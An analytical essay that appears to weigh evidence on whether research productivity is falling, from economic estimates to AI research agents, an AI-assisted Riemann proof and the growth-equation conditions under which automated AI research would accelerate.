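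The Chinese figure is not a credible measure of how fast ideas are running out, because Chinese firms could still learn from more advanced ones abroad, and the world's stock of possible inventions didn't shrink faster for them than for German firms. China stood out because its research budgets grew by more than a fifth every year. New laboratories take time to produce anything, and a firm that expands this fast probably hires less experienced people and duplicates some work. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the average, and find that the decline slowed to 7.3% a year in the 2010s.

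The same problem affects the American estimates to a lesser degree. When effort rises quickly, research productivity can fall because researchers duplicate each other's work (a low λ), even if discoveries are no harder to make (φ is 1). Bloom and colleagues assume in their main results that λ is 1. With λ at 0.75, the economy-wide fall since the 1930s would be about 19-fold instead of 41-fold, and with λ at 0.5 it would be about 9-fold. Productivity still falls in each case, but the size of the fall depends heavily on λ, and economists don't agree on its value.

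### Is it ideas or growth that is getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity covers everything between a research budget and economic growth. A fall could mean that researchers have fewer ideas, or that firms get less growth from the ideas they have. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tries to separate the two by linking patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021.

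Their data reproduce the basic puzzle, since research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. This ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, which suggests that earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at listed firms. These firms' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55% over the period.

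Extra research also came to yield more patents for individual firms. In the late 1970s a firm that spent 10% more on research could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by 2012–16 about 4.8% more. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its research would get far less than twice as many patents. In contrast to this increase, the average number of patents per firm declined after accounting for each firm's research spending.

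Fort and colleagues then looked at whether patents still led to growth. In the first five-year period, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth not accounted for by patents, firm size and firm age declined, especially after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

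The weakness of this measure is that firms can file more patents without inventing more. Patents per recipient have more than doubled since 1976, so strategic filing alone could produce a 1.5-fold rise in patents per research dollar. The stronger link between patents and growth makes it less likely that the extra patents are worthless. But patents could also be getting better at blocking competitors, which would help their owners without helping the economy.

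Ando, Bessen and Wang (*The Rising Returns to R&D*, 2025) found evidence of such rivalry in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The payoff from a firm's own research rose sharply, but they concluded that innovations also became obsolete faster as rivals replaced them. If a new product raises one firm's output by 4% of the industry total but takes 3% from its competitors, the industry gains only 1%. Researchers in such an industry could be highly productive for their employers while overall progress was slow.

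Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes slower productivity growth to markets instead. It cites research showing that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. New ideas then add less to overall productivity, just as an excellent new seed doesn't raise average crop yields if farmers don't buy it.

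This is a serious objection to the economy-wide figures and to some of the crop data, but not to the result for chips. Transistor density is an engineering measure, so it doesn't fall when the best chipmaker fails to win customers. In chips, the same percentage improvement did take far more research. The economy-wide figure probably combines harder research with weaker markets and more rivalry, and so overstates how much harder ideas have become to find.

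### Which divisor answers which question

The American productivity record since the 1930s gives very different results depending on the divisor.

| Productivity growth divided by | Change from the 1930s to the years after 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Down 1.8-fold |
| US population | Down about 4-fold |
| Research effort | Down 41-fold |

A test of whether progress is accelerating should not divide by population, inventors or research effort, because acceleration means that the growth rate of a capability is rising, however many people it takes. By this test, US productivity has not accelerated since the 1930s, and chips improved at a steady exponential rate from 1971 to 2014. A raw count of innovations can stand in for the growth rate only if the average percentage gain per innovation stays the same.

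Innovation should be divided by research effort, both to measure how hard progress is and to test the feedback Kurzweil describes. Better technology can make researchers more productive, but it can't raise the output of people who do no research. Innovation per person also depends on the share of people who do research, and Huebner's world average is further affected by changes in the composition of the world's population. So even if his list of events is sound, his falling rate per person is poor evidence about acceleration and an indirect measure of difficulty.

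Population matters more for the future, because it limits how long research effort can keep growing. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year after the 1930s, far faster than the population, because the country devoted a growing share of its resources to research, and that share can't rise forever. With the φ implied by Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate, effort growing at 4.3% a year sustains productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. If effort grew only as fast as a population increasing by 0.5% a year, productivity growth would eventually fall to about 0.15% a year, unless machines could do the work of additional researchers.

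## Whether AI that does research removes the limit

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, Huebner listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again. Smart thought machines were already taking over the work of innovating. Allen and Greaves treated discovery as something human minds do, so they didn't expect faster computers to speed it up much.

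By late 2026, AI agents were doing a measurable share of AI research, and a mathematician working with an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI has refuted one premise of the complexity brake and clearly helps with many research tasks, but there is much less evidence that it has raised the overall rate of innovation.

AI could lift a limit set by the human brain. It could also move Huebner's economic limit, because cheaper research makes more technologies worth developing. But this works only for technologies whose main cost is research. For example, even if AI designed Huebner's coast-to-coast canal for free, someone would still have to pay to dig it.

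### Capable AI without a science of the mind

Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that programmers would need a scientific understanding of human cognition before they could write software as capable as people. Developers have since trained large neural networks without that understanding, first on text and then on problems with checkable answers. The networks gained abilities that nobody programmed in and nobody can fully explain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), discusses these systems in *An Alien Mind* under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand". He became confident in mid-2023 that this kind of training would scale, and three years later he writes that the resulting models can carry out research projects.

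This refutes the premise that AI needs a theory of the brain, and so removes the main reason Allen and Greaves gave for a late singularity. If AI doesn't need such a theory, slow progress in brain science won't delay it.

Allen and Greaves still seem right about how hard the brain is to understand. In 2024 neuroscientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many, and even a complete wiring diagram doesn't explain how an animal thinks. Kurzweil expected studies of the brain to guide AI, but the brain has mattered less to AI than either he or Allen and Greaves thought.

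The general idea of a brake also remains plausible, because developers made up for the missing theory with effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Fast progress is compatible with a strong brake when inputs grow even faster.

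### Research agents at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI tried to measure how much coding agents speed up its own research. It estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference tasks, which involve writing the code that runs finished models.

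These percentages are hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The figures understate how much agents have improved if researchers give better agents harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents.

Agents also need more help with longer tasks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

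By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But Jungco (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that nobody has shown that scientific output rises in proportion to agent hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but computing power was also growing and could account for some of the increase. Of the three outputs that OpenAI tracks, lines of code and number of experiments measure activity, and only the third, an index of model capability, comes close to measuring results.

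Speeding up some tasks can also have little effect on how long a whole project takes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 30 days of the work. Even if they do it instantly, the project still takes 70 days, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.4. If they could do 60 days of the work instantly, it would speed up by a factor of 2.5. As agents get faster, the share of the work they can do soon matters more than their speed.

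### Can AI decide which experiments to run?

Research also requires choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits.

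The test has eight problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. In that problem, the researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best attempt set the standard.

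The main result is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model has a ratio of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

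The final scores have improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's result, they doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant acceleration. A model can reach the expert's score far sooner and then improve little beyond it. This would be expected if each further gain takes more computing than the last, a problem that a better researcher also faces.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature. It found no truly new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The results therefore don't show that AI can refine but not invent, and forty hours on a fixed problem is probably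 too short to test whether people or AI can invent.

The problems were also unusually convenient, because researchers could see a reliable score after each experiment, whereas real research often lacks a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the ratios for two models fell by about half, but with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

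TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, and models seem to be worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had already reached a view on each pair. The model the paper highlights agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

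### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight bound on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

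Alpöge guided much of the search. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the mathematics, then moved the search to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day.

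Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, so AI researchers would face it too. But this problem hadn't changed since 1859, and people had failed at it for more than 160 years, so its difficulty depended partly on who was trying. In his pond analogy, AI is a new kind of net that reaches fish nobody could catch before, so the catch should jump when people start using it. Whether the catch then declines depends on how many fish live at the new depth and how fast the nets keep improving, and we can't learn either from one proof.

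The proof also lets people know that a result is true without understanding why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 100 pages a day, it would take almost seven years to read. On Jones's account, innovators have to learn what came before them. Here they can use the theorem without doing so, but they can't learn methods from a proof that nobody can read, so the next discovery may depend on machines too.

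Mathematics suits AI better than most fields because a computer can quickly check an answer, whereas a new drug has to be tested in people. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### When automated researchers outrun rising difficulty

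To keep raising the growth rate of technology, automated researchers have to add effort faster than discoveries get harder. In the growth equation, the growth rate is θ S^λ A^(φ − 1), where S is research effort and A the level of technology. Suppose that better technology lets people run proportionally more automated researchers. For example, if AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many. Then S = cA, where c is a constant, and

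growth rate = θ c^λ A^(λ + φ − 1)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ + φ is greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, growth slows, even if machines do all the research and their number keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

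Bloom and colleagues' estimates of φ for the US economy and for chips can be used directly in this condition. For AI software, the growth rates of the technology and of research effort give a rough estimate. If both rates have been steady, the first divided by the second equals λ / (1 − φ). When φ is below 1, this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds 1.

Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, effort weighted by cost grew about threefold. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list for large models range from 2.5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) to tenfold (Ho). The ratio of algorithmic progress to growth in effort is therefore between 0.8 and 2.1, measured by logarithms because growth compounds.

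| Technology | λ + φ, if λ is 1 | Growth rate after A and research effort both double |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −1.4 | 0.2 times as high |
| AI software, lowest estimate | 0.8 | 0.9 times as high |
| AI software, highest estimate | 1.5 | 1.4 times as high |
| Computer chips | 1.8 | 1.7 times as high |

A lower value of λ would move the sums closer to 1, but none would cross it, because the ratio of growth rates stays the same. The estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold, so these data can't show whether fully automated AI research would accelerate. The sum for chips is well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues describe traditional industries, including semiconductors, as falling below 1, but they mean φ alone. A φ below 1 rules out acceleration with a fixed number of researchers, but not with a number that grows as the technology improves.

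For the economy as a whole, the estimate of φ is −1.4, far short of the threshold of 1. The true value is probably higher, because weak markets and rivalry between firms make ideas look harder to find than they are, but it would have to be much higher to reach 1. Automated researchers could still raise economic growth if people kept building more of them, much as past growth depended on training more and more researchers. With the same estimate of φ, research effort growing by 10% a year would eventually support productivity growth of about 2.8% a year, more than twice what the historical rate of 4.3% would support.

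### How close AI research is to the threshold

Research effort rises in proportion to A only if machines do all the work. Since people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current strength of the feedback. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI speeds up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. These reports could easily be wrong by enough to change whether the gain reaches 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing.

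Their estimate leaves out gains from choosing better experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn tried to add. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index since December 2025. If the same holds at the largest AI companies and AI directs every experiment, the feedback sustains itself across most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the feedback sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations.

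Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning. On this scale, progress sped up once and then kept a steady pace. But if every 4.6-point gain doubles experimental efficiency, then efficiency doubles about three times a year, which is exponential growth.

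### Experiments, computing power and other bottlenecks

Experiments need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of products. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a thousand extra automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Choosing better experiments would ease the shortage, which is why the TasteVal result matters. Nobody has a good estimate of how far clever researchers can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it from changes in prices, but their results were inconclusive.

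Some work also has to happen in order. Two chips can run two experiments at once, but not if the second depends on the first one's result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after machines do all research and development.

Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted only hours earlier about progress he and Alpöge had made on related questions. Copies of one model might duplicate work even more than people do, because they have the same training. Historical estimates of λ are based on human researchers, so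 they may be too high for machines.

AI may also speed up only part of a technology. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total only to about 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls when most of the remaining computing is in the process AI can't improve. They also distinguish narrow abilities useful for AI research from broad ones useful to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while technology as a whole advances at about the same rate as before, which would support Kurzweil's claim about computing but not his claim about overall progress.

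### Counting innovations when machines invent

AI also makes it harder to measure innovation by counting. Suppose AI makes scientific papers so much easier to write that twice as many appear each month as two years before, while the population hardly grows. Papers per person would nearly double, which would be a sharp rise in innovation by Huebner's method. But if most of the extra papers had little new in them, the number of discoveries might hardly have changed.

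A chronology has the opposite problem, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably get one entry, the same as a routine shuttle flight. Patents don't show AI's share of the work at all. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor under US law. If a person invents something with a lot of help from AI, the patent lists only the person, so patents per inventor can rise even if people contribute less.

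Huebner meant innovations per person to show how innovative the average person is, but the rate no longer measures that once machines also invent. Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 100 innovations a year, and then 9,000 AI agents join them and the total rises to 300. If the population stays the same, innovations per person triple and Huebner's decline reverses. Innovations per researcher, counting the agents, fall by 70%, as the complexity brake predicts. Innovations per person show how much innovation society gets for its size, while innovations per researcher show how hard innovation has become.

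The second figure requires a way to count AI agents, and a head count doesn't work for software that can be copied. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by a wage. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The experts on TasteVal earned $119 an hour, or $952 for an eight-hour day, so by this method the spending counts as about 2.5 extra researchers. But Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on TasteVal, while the experts cost $9,123. At that ratio, $2,400 of AI does work that would cost about $78,000 from experts, or about 80 days' pay.

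If AI doubled a researcher's output, research productivity would therefore fall by over 40% on the first measure and by about 98% on the second, even though output per human researcher would double.
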